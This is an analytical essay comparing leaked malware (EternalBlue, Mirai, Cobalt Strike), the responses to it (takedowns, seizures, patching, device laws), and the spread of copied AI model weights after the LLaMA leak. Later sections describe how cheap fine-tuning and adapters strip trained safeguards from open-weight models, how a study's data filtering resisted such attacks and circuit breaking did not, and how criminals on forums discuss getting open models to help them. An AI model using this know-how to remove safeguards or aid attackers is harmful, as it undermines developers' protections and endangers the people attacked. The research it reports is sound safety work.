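Removing a leaked file quickly can keep some people from getting it. If 100 people a day download the file, about four will have copies if the host removes it within an hour, compared with 700 if the host waits a week. Four copies are still too many to recall, but fast removal could prevent some attacks if most of the other 696 people are beginners who wouldn't look elsewhere. It is hard to tell whether removal has ever prevented an attack without knowing who downloaded a file and what they did with it.

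Deleting the DarkSword upload from GitHub would have achieved even less. At least four groups had the exploits before anybody uploaded them, so the deletion would not have affected those groups.

### Prosecuting Mirai's authors

Paras Jha and Josiah White ran ProTraf Solutions, which sold DDoS protection to Minecraft servers. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), they also launched the attacks they offered to stop, and they brought in Dalton Norman to help build and run the Mirai botnet. The FBI traced Mirai to the three men within about four months of the code's release. They pleaded guilty in December 2017, and in September 2018 a federal judge in Alaska sentenced each to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service. In return for lighter sentences, they had agreed to help the FBI and researchers against other botnets.

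Mirai's source code had been public for 14 months when its creators pleaded guilty. The number of Mirai bots had already fallen from 600,000 to about 100,000 by February 2017, so the pleas can't have caused that drop. Famera and colleagues report that in the month of the pleas, the variant Satori infected more than 280,000 devices within 12 hours. The original botnet was about that size when it attacked Brian Krebs's website.

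The prosecutions may have deterred some people, and the authors' help may have led to other arrests, but neither effect is visible in counts of Mirai infections. If Krebs was right that the author published the code as cover, the threat of arrest could even have made things worse, since a slower investigation might have left the code private for longer.

Arresting a botnet's operator has a more direct effect, because that person controls the infected machines. In January 2019 a British court jailed the man behind the attacks on Lonestar Cell for 32 months. This stopped him, but other people could still use the same code.

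Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks the servers criminals use to control malware, quotes a saying that takedowns without arrests merely produce smarter criminals. Its *Botnet Threat Update Jul*, covering the second half of 2025, describes a Europol-led operation in November against the servers of several malware families. Police arrested the alleged developer of one of them, VenomRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, but arrested nobody over another, Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords.

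Rhadamanthys nevertheless fell much further. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) found 113 VenomRAT servers in the first half of 2026, down 39% from 185 in the earlier period. Rhadamanthys had 604 servers in the earlier period and then dropped out of the 20 most common families. The last family on that list had 65 servers, so Rhadamanthys fell by at least 89%. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Latrodectus, which installs other malware, gives the saying some support because it came back within months of a takedown in May 2025. But it too had left the list by 2026.

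### The March 2026 botnet seizures

On 19 March 2026, US investigators seized domains and virtual servers used by the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against their suspected operators. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Aisuru had issued over 200,000 attack commands and JackSkid over 90,000. The botnets' operators also rented the infected devices to other criminals.

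KimWolf seems to have stopped. Nokia, which sells equipment to internet providers and took part in the operation, reported three months later that the botnet was inactive and that record-breaking attacks had slowed. But Nokia's *One year later* (2026) also says that more than 20 smaller botnets had taken KimWolf's place and were competing for the same devices. The median attack used 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands.

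The number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks each day had risen from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million over a year. Most of that year came before the seizures, so the increase doesn't show that the operation made things worse. Nokia calls its figures point-in-time estimates. It had reason to stress both the remaining threat, because it sells a product for blocking botnets, and the operation's success, because it took part in the operation.

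Cloudflare's counts are harder to reconcile with a simple success:

| 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second | All network-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 130 | 10.0 million |
| April–June | 805 | 13.2 million |
| July–September | 251 | 18.2 million |

The largest attacks became six times as common in the quarter after the seizures, according to Cloudflare's *DDoS Threat Report H1 2026* (2026). They then fell by 69%, which Cloudflare's *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3* (2026) calls "possibly a reflection" of the police action. That still left almost twice as many as in the first quarter, which was mostly before the seizures. The totals in the last column, from The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026), rose throughout.

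The fall came more than three months after the seizures, which is strange if the seizures caused it. One possible explanation is that many of the very large attacks in the second quarter didn't rely on botnets of this kind. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This takes far fewer machines than flooding the victim directly. One type of reflection attack grew by 580% in the second quarter and almost disappeared in the third, much like the attacks above 1 terabit. Cloudflare doesn't say which attacks used which method, so this explanation is a guess.

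Nokia's figures fit the third quarter better. If each device sends 8 to 31 megabits per second, the range implied by the record attack of November 2025, 25,000 devices produce 0.2 to 0.8 terabits per second. A typical attack from one of KimWolf's successors would therefore stay below 1 terabit per second, however many such attacks there were.

Other police action took place during the period these counts cover. Cloudflare suggests that a fall in attack traffic after April could reflect Operation PowerOFF, in which 21 countries acted against services that sell DDoS attacks. The trend also depends on whose customers are under attack. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that the security company Link11 found 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but that their intensity reached new highs.

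Spamhaus and Censys reported opposite trends in the number of Aisuru command servers. Spamhaus found 594 in the first half of 2026, 42% fewer than in the previous six months, but command servers of all kinds fell by 30% in that time. Censys used ThreatFox, a public database of malicious servers reported by volunteers. Only 9% of Aisuru's listed addresses were still active after the seizures, but within four months the number of known servers was more than double what it had been before the seizures. Censys warns that this shows the direction of the change rather than its precise size, since more reports don't necessarily mean more servers. Both counts could be roughly right, because Spamhaus's half-year includes eleven weeks before the seizures.

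Aisuru could well have recovered, because seizing a server does not fix the weaknesses in the infected devices. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that after an earlier US takedown, in August 2025, other botnets took over the freed devices within days. KimWolf had spread through residential proxies, which are programs on home devices that relay other people's internet traffic, usually for paying customers. A flaw in many of these programs let anyone who rented the relay take over the device. The arrest of KimWolf's alleged administrator did not fix the flaw, and according to Nokia, more than two dozen groups were exploiting it by June 2026.

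Internet providers can get some of the effect of a seizure without a court order by blocking their customers' devices from contacting known command servers. When a Latin American provider began doing this on 7 May, outgoing attack traffic immediately fell by what Nokia describes as a terabit-scale amount. The devices remain infected, so the provider has to keep its list of servers up to date to stop them from receiving orders.

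### The campaign against unlicensed Cobalt Strike

The best-known case of a crackdown reducing the use of a hacking tool is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder. Criminals and state hackers also use unlicensed copies to control computers they have broken into. In March 2023 a US court allowed Fortra, which owns the program, to act with Microsoft and a health-sector security group against the servers running these copies. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* explains that the order let them notify internet providers, who then took servers offline.

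Fortra's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) says that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. In July 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them, or 86%.

Fortra measured the 80% figure itself and did not publish its method. The figure presumably covers copies running on detectable servers. A copy stored on a criminal's disk can't be detected until it is used, so even an accurate figure would show only that use fell, and the campaign did not recall the program.

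Spamhaus's counts allow a partial check. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) reported a 41% fall in Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2024. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* reported a 12% rise in the second half, to about three times the 1,257 servers of the next most common family. The first three figures below are estimates calculated from these reports.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers found |
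|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | About 5,700 |
| January–June 2024 | About 3,400 |
| July–December 2024 | About 3,800 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 |

When Fortra announced its result in March 2025, Spamhaus's count had fallen by only about a third since late 2023 and was rising again. The count could have fallen steeply earlier in 2023, which this series doesn't cover, but it would have had to drop by about 70% between early and late 2023 for the two measures to agree.

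The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Spamhaus seems to count servers found over six months, while Fortra may have counted those running at one time. Fortra says that its takedowns became faster, so that a server it detected in the United States stayed online for under a week on average, while the global average was under two weeks. A count of 4,107 servers in six months works out to about 158 new ones a week. If each lasts four weeks, about 630 are running at any moment, compared with about 158 if each lasts one week. Faster takedowns could therefore cut the number in use by 75% without changing Spamhaus's count.

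By the first half of 2026, Spamhaus's count was about 80% lower than in late 2023. Most of the drop came in those six months, a year after Fortra's announcement. Spamhaus couldn't tell whether disruption, a change in attackers' tactics or both had caused it. The number of malicious servers of all kinds at the Chinese hosting companies Alibaba and Tencent also fell by more than 60% in that period, so a clean-up by hosts could have contributed.

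Attackers could also use Sliver, a free program with similar uses, which grew from 1,904 servers to 3,008 while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341. If every added Sliver server had replaced a Cobalt Strike one, the switch would account for 47% of the loss. Servers for all the testing tools on Spamhaus's lists fell by 22% in total, less than the 30% fall in command servers generally. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the same pattern earlier, in 2024, when Cobalt Strike declined and both Sliver and a rival called Brute Ratel grew.

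In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review*, Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the servers detected for tools of this kind. Its share was declining, partly because Recorded Future had begun to track more competing tools.

The campaign probably reduced the use of Cobalt Strike, though outsiders can't confirm the 80% figure or its timing. It reduced attacks by less, because some attackers switched tools. The campaign also had advantages that nobody had against Mirai. Fortra owns Cobalt Strike and could go to court over unlicensed copies, whereas anyone may copy Sliver. Fortra also keeps changing new versions to make them harder to pirate, and it has sent takedown notices continuously since 2023, while most police operations are over in a day.

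### Patches for Windows, routers and iPhones

Microsoft's patch of 14 March 2017 covered only the versions of Windows it still supported. Within a day of WannaCry's outbreak, the company also issued an emergency patch for Windows XP and two other old versions. The emergency patch probably prevented few WannaCry infections. In Kaspersky's figures from the month of the outbreak, about 98% of infected computers ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed the ordinary patch in March. XP machines tended to crash instead of passing the worm on. The emergency patch may have been more useful against NotPetya six weeks later.

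It is hard to say how many machines stayed vulnerable after the patches. In May 2019, searches of Shodan, an index of internet-connected machines, still showed about 1.7 million exposed to EternalBlue. That count missed computers inside office networks, as any scan from outside does, and there seems to be no newer public count made the same way.

Repairs work faster when one company can make them for everyone. After a Mirai variant knocked Deutsche Telekom's routers offline in November 2016, the company issued new router software, which customers could load by restarting the device. Infections at the affected European providers fell within two weeks. At Telefónica Colombia, the number of Mirai bots had fallen by 98.5% by the end of February 2017, a larger percentage drop than after any server seizure for which figures exist. It isn't known whether Telefónica Colombia repaired the devices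 or blocked the traffic that spread the infection.

Most household devices have no one to maintain their software. More than 500,000 machines on the internet still run Boa, a small web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005, according to Censys. Boa often arrives in the software that a chip manufacturer supplies with its chips, and the company that sells the finished camera or router may not know it is there. The owner can't replace Boa alone because the device accepts only complete software packages from its manufacturer, which stops releasing them when it ends support for the product.

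iPhones are easier to patch because Apple makes both the device and its software. Its updates stopped Coruna and DarkSword on up-to-date iPhones, but not on the many still running old software. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to patch three of the flaws that Coruna exploited. The agency could not order anyone else to patch them.

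### Rules for new devices

Since 29 April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned factory passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every device, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Manufacturers must also tell buyers how long they will supply security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Its main requirements apply from December 2027.

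US law is weaker. A 2020 act sets security standards only for devices the federal government buys, and a newer labelling scheme for consumer products is voluntary, as Censys points out.

These laws will take years to have much effect, because they apply to new products. If households replace one device in seven each year, the share of old ones still in use after five years is

$$\left(\frac{6}{7}\right)^5\approx 0.46$$

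A ban on default passwords would also have done little against KimWolf, which got in through a flaw in other software. According to Nokia, some cheap Android boxes leave the factory with a backdoor installed. A manufacturer that allows this is unlikely to obey a rule about passwords. It is too early to tell whether the British law has reduced infections, and nobody seems to have published a measurement.

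### The four responses compared

| Response | Best measured result | How long it lasted | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing copies | None | Copies stayed public for years | A host that acts before anyone downloads the file |
| Arresting authors | No visible fall in Mirai infections | – | A suspect within reach of the police |
| Seizing servers: botnets | KimWolf inactive; typical attacks much smaller | At least three months for KimWolf, perhaps less than four for Aisuru | Cooperation between countries and hosting companies |
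| Seizing servers: Cobalt Strike | A fall of about 80%, by the owner's count | Still falling in 2026 | An owner with legal rights and years of takedown notices |
| Repairing targets | A 98.5% fall in one provider's network | As long as the machines stay repaired | Somebody able to update the machines |

Repairs have the strongest record, because the falls were large and attackers couldn't undo them by renting a new server. They are limited by how many machines anyone can reach. A provider can update its own routers within days, but nobody can do that for half a million cameras and routers of different brands, some from companies that no longer support them.

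Seizures are still worth carrying out. Smaller attacks are easier to withstand, and a botnet can't attack while it is offline. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that police operations often had only a temporary effect. That can still be valuable if somebody uses the time to repair the devices.

There is little sign that this happened in 2026. KimWolf looked for devices whose maintenance service, meant for software developers, was open to other machines. Censys found that the number of devices exposing this service to the internet dropped by more than 500 straight after the March seizures. By the summer it was back to roughly its level of a year earlier.

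## How copied AI model weights are adapted

People modify a copied AI model by training it further, rather than by editing code as they do with leaked malware. This is called fine-tuning, and it can cost a few hundred dollars even when the original training cost millions. It requires a copy of the weights and a fairly small set of examples.

### What a weights file contains

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each prediction takes billions of multiplications, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, the smallest takes about 14 gigabytes and the largest about 130.

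Running the model also requires a computer with enough memory and software that does the calculations in the right order, which Meta had published. The model runs without contacting Meta, so the company could not monitor or disable copies.

LLaMA's hardware requirements were modest. According to Meta's paper, quoted by Willison (2023), the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI calculations. Rounding a model's weights, called quantization, makes the model smaller. At half a byte per weight, the smallest LLaMA shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes, though it usually becomes a little less accurate.

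Willison reports in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that by 14 March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody had it running on a Pixel 5 phone at one second per token. The phone has 8 gigabytes of memory, so this was almost certainly a compressed copy of the smallest version.

### Why fine-tuning costs so little

Meta trained the smallest LLaMA on one trillion tokens of text. The model learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but not how to follow instructions. Given a question, it might write more questions, because that is a plausible continuation of the text. Researchers at Stanford University taught it to answer using 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, the whole set would have been about one nineteen-thousandth the size of the original training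 text.

Fine-tuning can still take a lot of memory if it changes every weight, because the training software has to keep extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, described a way to avoid most of this, called low-rank adaptation. The weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. Instead of changing a matrix $W$, the method leaves it fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

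$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose that $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, then multiplying them gives a matrix the same size as $W$. The 8 is called the rank. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, and $B$ starts out filled with zeros so that the model initially behaves exactly as before. With these dimensions, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses as its example, the number of values to train is

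$$8\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)=65{,}536$$

The full matrix has 16,777,216 numbers, so the method trains one number for every 256 in the original. For a square matrix with $d$ rows and a rank of $r$, the method trains $2r/d$ as many numbers as the full matrix has, so the saving grows with the size of the model.

The thin matrices can't produce every possible change to $W$. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task takes only fairly simple changes, and their tests supported this. DeBERTa, a model with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 91.3 on a standard set of language tasks when they trained 4.7 million numbers with the new method. Earlier work had reported 91.1 after training all of the model's weights. These tasks were narrow, and Hu and colleagues expected harder ones to need more trainable numbers.

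When Hu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation instead of ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Speed improved less, with only about a third more text processed per second, because the computer still has to run the whole model on every example.

It also produces a small file. A full fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, but the matrices $A$ and $B$ took up 35 megabytes when Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 and adapted only some of the model's matrices. One hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

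People can therefore share the small file, often called an adapter, without sharing the model. Anyone who already has the same model can add the adapter to it and later subtract it. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of adapters are available on Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people publish models. An adapter contains none of the original weights, so a host that searched for copies of the original would not find the adapter, but an adapter is useless without the matching model.

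### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company said it would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta wanted outsiders to study the model, and it cited preventing misuse as a reason for the restrictions.

They held for a week, until Friday, 3 March, when somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link was to a torrent, in which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so no single company hosts it. CyberScoop reported that somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page for the model. Vice called the leak the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

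*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people soon put copies of Meta's LLaMA weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee with the username osanseviero told users that Meta considered one upload an unauthorised distribution. The employee asked both sides to explain their positions in public.

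The request to GitHub had the widest reach. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) complained about one repository, or project page, and said that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the group. That figure isn't a count of people who had the model, because a GitHub user can copy a repository with one click, and the notice covered pages that helped people download LLaMA as well as pages that hosted it. The notice didn't affect the torrent or copies on people's own computers.

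### Alpaca and Vicuna

The Stanford researchers announced their fine-tuned model, Alpaca, on 13 March, ten days after the leak. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write most of their 52,000 examples in the same style. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) report in *Alpaca* that generating the examples cost less than $500. The training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

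Vicuna followed on 30 March. A research group called LMSYS made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a public website. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives a training cost of about $300.

| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
| Cost of examples | Under $500 | Nothing |
| Cost of training | Under $100 | About $300 |
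| Claimed quality | Level with text-davinci-003 | More than 90% of ChatGPT's |

The Decoder reported that Vicuna cost half as much as Alpaca because its examples were free. Vicuna's training alone cost at least three times as much as Alpaca's, as one might expect for a model almost twice the size. Neither project's cost includes what Meta spent training LLaMA or what OpenAI spent on the models that wrote the examples, so both projects got most of their value from work that others had paid for.

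The claims about quality rest on weak tests. Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true share of wins could plausibly be from 43% to 58%. The test also covered mostly everyday tasks such as writing emails, and Alpaca made elementary mistakes, like naming the wrong capital for Tanzania. LMSYS used another AI model, GPT-4, to judge Vicuna and described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". But even if both teams overestimated their models, they had turned LLaMA into a usable chatbot for a few hundred dollars.

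The Stanford team that made Alpaca probably obtained LLaMA with Meta's permission, not through the leak. University researchers could apply to Meta for the model, and the team asked the company for guidance before releasing its own weights. The leak mattered more for later developers, because the team had published its examples and training code, and anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could use them to make a model very similar to Alpaca for under $100.

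Taori and colleagues knew that publishing their method could help people with bad intentions. They argued that the method was so simple that sharing the details added little risk, and that other researchers would benefit a great deal. Their public demonstration had a content filter and a hidden mark in the text to identify Alpaca's output, but they acknowledged that users who trained their own version could avoid both. Closing the demonstration on 21 March therefore had no effect on anyone running a model at home. The team closed it because of hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies, while the code stayed public, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

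Meta said at the time of the leak that it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023). Within five months, in July 2023, it released Llama 2, a better model that anyone could download under a licence that let most businesses use it. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. With these models available, people had little reason to look for a leaked copy of the first version, so LLaMA is a poor test of how long a determined developer could keep a leaked model out of circulation.

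### Counting derivative models

People have published a very large number of derivative models. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. Uploaders there can add a tag naming the model theirs came from. The researchers used these tags to draw family trees showing which models people had fine-tuned, compressed, merged with others or extended with an adapter.

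One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives. Eighteen of them came directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were only compressed versions. The other five were fine-tuned, and people built further models from two of them. The model with the most direct derivatives on the site was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images.

The records contain 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. In 40,922 cases the parent was also a fine-tuned model, so about one in five fine-tuned models was at least two steps from its original. About 6% were at least three steps away. A few chains, which include other kinds of derivative, were nearly 40 generations long.

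These figures are probably too low. Fine-tuned models with a recorded parent make up about 10% of the site, but the parent is recorded only if the uploader or their software tagged it. Laufer and colleagues found that models without any recorded relatives were also much more likely to lack a description, so many of them could be unlabelled derivatives. Someone who copied a model without permission would have a particular reason to leave out the tag. The study also can't include models that people share privately or keep on their own computers.

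Comparing models' weights would establish descent more reliably than reading their tags, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Laufer and colleagues mention weights as a possible source of evidence for future work, but comparing them across nearly two million models would take far more storage and computing.

The number of derivatives also doesn't show how many people use them. Many uploads may be experiments that nobody but the uploader ran. Download counts help somewhat, but one person can download the same model many times, and a company can use one copy to serve thousands of customers.

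The records show that developers have limited control over the licence terms of later versions. In about 15% of the 320,065 parent and child pairs with recorded licences, the child's licence differed from the parent's, usually by having fewer restrictions. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When a Gemma derivative was labelled with a different licence, it was most often one of two that have no such conditions.

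Laufer and colleagues interpret this as pressure towards openness outweighing the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain some of it, because an uploader may pick a familiar licence without reading the original. Changing the label doesn't cancel the original terms, but the next person to download the model may never learn about them. Derivatives also had descriptions about half as long as their parents' on average, and about 30% of derivatives had text labelled as automatically generated.

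### Safeguards that survive release

People have repeatedly used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards that developers trained into open-weight models. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of their methods failed within a few hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights).

One likely reason is that developers usually add safeguards after the model has learned the dangerous material, which leaves the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues tried instead to prevent models from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

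To avoid reading hundreds of millions of documents closely, the researchers first searched them for a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. For one version of the filter, they discarded the rest. For another, in the last stage of training, they used a small AI model to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

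To avoid handling dangerous information, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Each question had four possible answers, and always choosing the longest got 46% right, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model assessed each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

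The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, which is useful because most people who adapt a model don't want to remove its safeguards but can do so by accident. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading earlier method.

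O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and somebody who can afford that can probably afford to run it for longer. They suggest that good training material would be harder to get than computing time, since the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. But this cost protects a released model only until one person pays it and publishes the result, perhaps as an adapter of a few dozen megabytes, which everyone else could then use for free.

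Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information somebody gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. This matters less when the information is easy to find, because somebody who can easily find a passage to give the model could also read it themselves.

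It is unclear how well the results would apply to the most capable models. The test models were small and weaker than others of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to hold conversations. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. The researchers also tested only their own attacks, and somebody else might find a better one.

Filtering seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general behaviour. When other researchers filtered out insulting or otherwise harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because technical help requires precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can pick up an insulting tone from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering could make a released model less useful to someone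 without scientific training, but it would do little to prevent harassment or fraud. It also has to happen before training, so it can't protect any model whose weights people already have.

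## How far malware leaks are a guide to leaked AI models

A developer whose weights have got out can't collect the copies any more than the NSA could. Some writers go further and expect such models to spread and do harm as malware has. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing.
2. One surviving copy is enough to replace all the others.
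3. Many people will adapt the file to their own purposes.
4. The original developer has no control over what they do with it.

The conclusion is that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, and that misuse of the model will spread as misuse of EternalBlue and Mirai did.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes nearly the same argument about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. He expects criminals to sell access to such models, "just as we have dark economies around malware, zero-day exploits" and stolen passwords. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes the first half of the argument, that publication has no "undo" function, and adds that a leaked model is effectively open.

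Hardly anybody disputes the first half. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, stress the benefits of open models, but they also list the inability to withdraw access among the features that set these models apart. The second half needs more support, because the first two premises are true of any digital file, including harmless ones. How much damage follows depends on several other things, and malware is a better guide to some of them than to others:

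| | Leaked malware | Copied model weights | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, though the files are large | Yes |
| Skill and hardware to run | From very little skill to a great deal; ordinary computers | Little skill to start; costly or rented hardware for the strongest models | Partly |
| Ease of adaptation | Easy with source code, harder with a binary | Cheap, and often unnecessary | Yes |
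| Whether targets can be repaired | One patch stops every copy of an exploit | No single patch is enough | Poorly for exploits, better for Mirai |
| Loss of value with age | As people update their machines | As better models appear and software improves | Partly |
| Lawful uses | Few, mainly research and security testing | Many | No |
| Tracing of descent | Copied code often turns up on victims' machines | An attack need not contain any part of the model | Poorly |

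### Running, adapting and tracing a copied model

The strongest open-weight models are much larger than LLaMA was. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's next model, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes per weight, the model is 640 gigabytes and takes about 14 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it needs 160 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any home computer has.

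Attackers can get around this by renting hardware or waiting. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a very long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

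The need for hardware gives the police something to look for. If criminals sell access to models, as Saxe expects, their customers have to connect to servers, which investigators could seize as they do a botnet's command servers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that specialist model-hosting companies know which models they are running. But a general cloud company usually doesn't know, and a small group can run its own copy without customers or a public address.

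A leaked model is at least as easy to adapt as leaked malware was, and attackers may not need to adapt it. *Working mechanism of Eternalblue and its application in ransomworm* (2021) compared the leaked exploit with later versions and found that WannaCry's makers had changed it only slightly, while NotPetya's copy was almost identical to the original. Both groups put their own work into the program around the exploit. Somebody with a copied model can likewise write software that gives it tools and keeps it working through a long task. Safeguards don't seem to be much of an obstacle, since AISI reported that they barely affected its tests of recent open-weight models.

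Criminals are interested in open-weight models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions resemble the forum posts about EternalBlue in April 2017. Scans soon confirmed that people were using the NSA's tools, but nobody seems to have published a count of attacks carried out with open-weight models.

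Such a count would be hard to make. Researchers could recognise Mirai's descendants because the copied program, including its mistakes, was running on the victim's device. A model stays on the attacker's computer, and the victim sees only what it produced, which could be an exploit that a person might have written. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, made a related point in 2024, saying that modified models may be difficult to monitor unless the person who changed them uploads them publicly. If copied models do cause harm, the record will probably be much less complete than it is for Mirai.

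AI models differ most clearly from Mirai in their lawful uses. AISI lists several advantages of open-weight models: an organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work, and rely on a version that the supplier can't change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires the weights. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which also have lawful users, are closer precedents than Mirai. But Fortra could enforce its legal rights over Cobalt Strike, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. A host therefore has no reason to treat a copy as suspicious.

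### Why a patch doesn't retire a model

Patching worked better than anything else against leaked exploits, but a model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits doesn't depend on any one flaw. A patch removes one possible target, and whoever runs the model can have it look for another.

Mirai already had some of this advantage, since its operators could add new passwords and exploits when old ones stopped working. But a person had to find each one. The worry is that a leaked model could do most of this work for anyone who has a copy.

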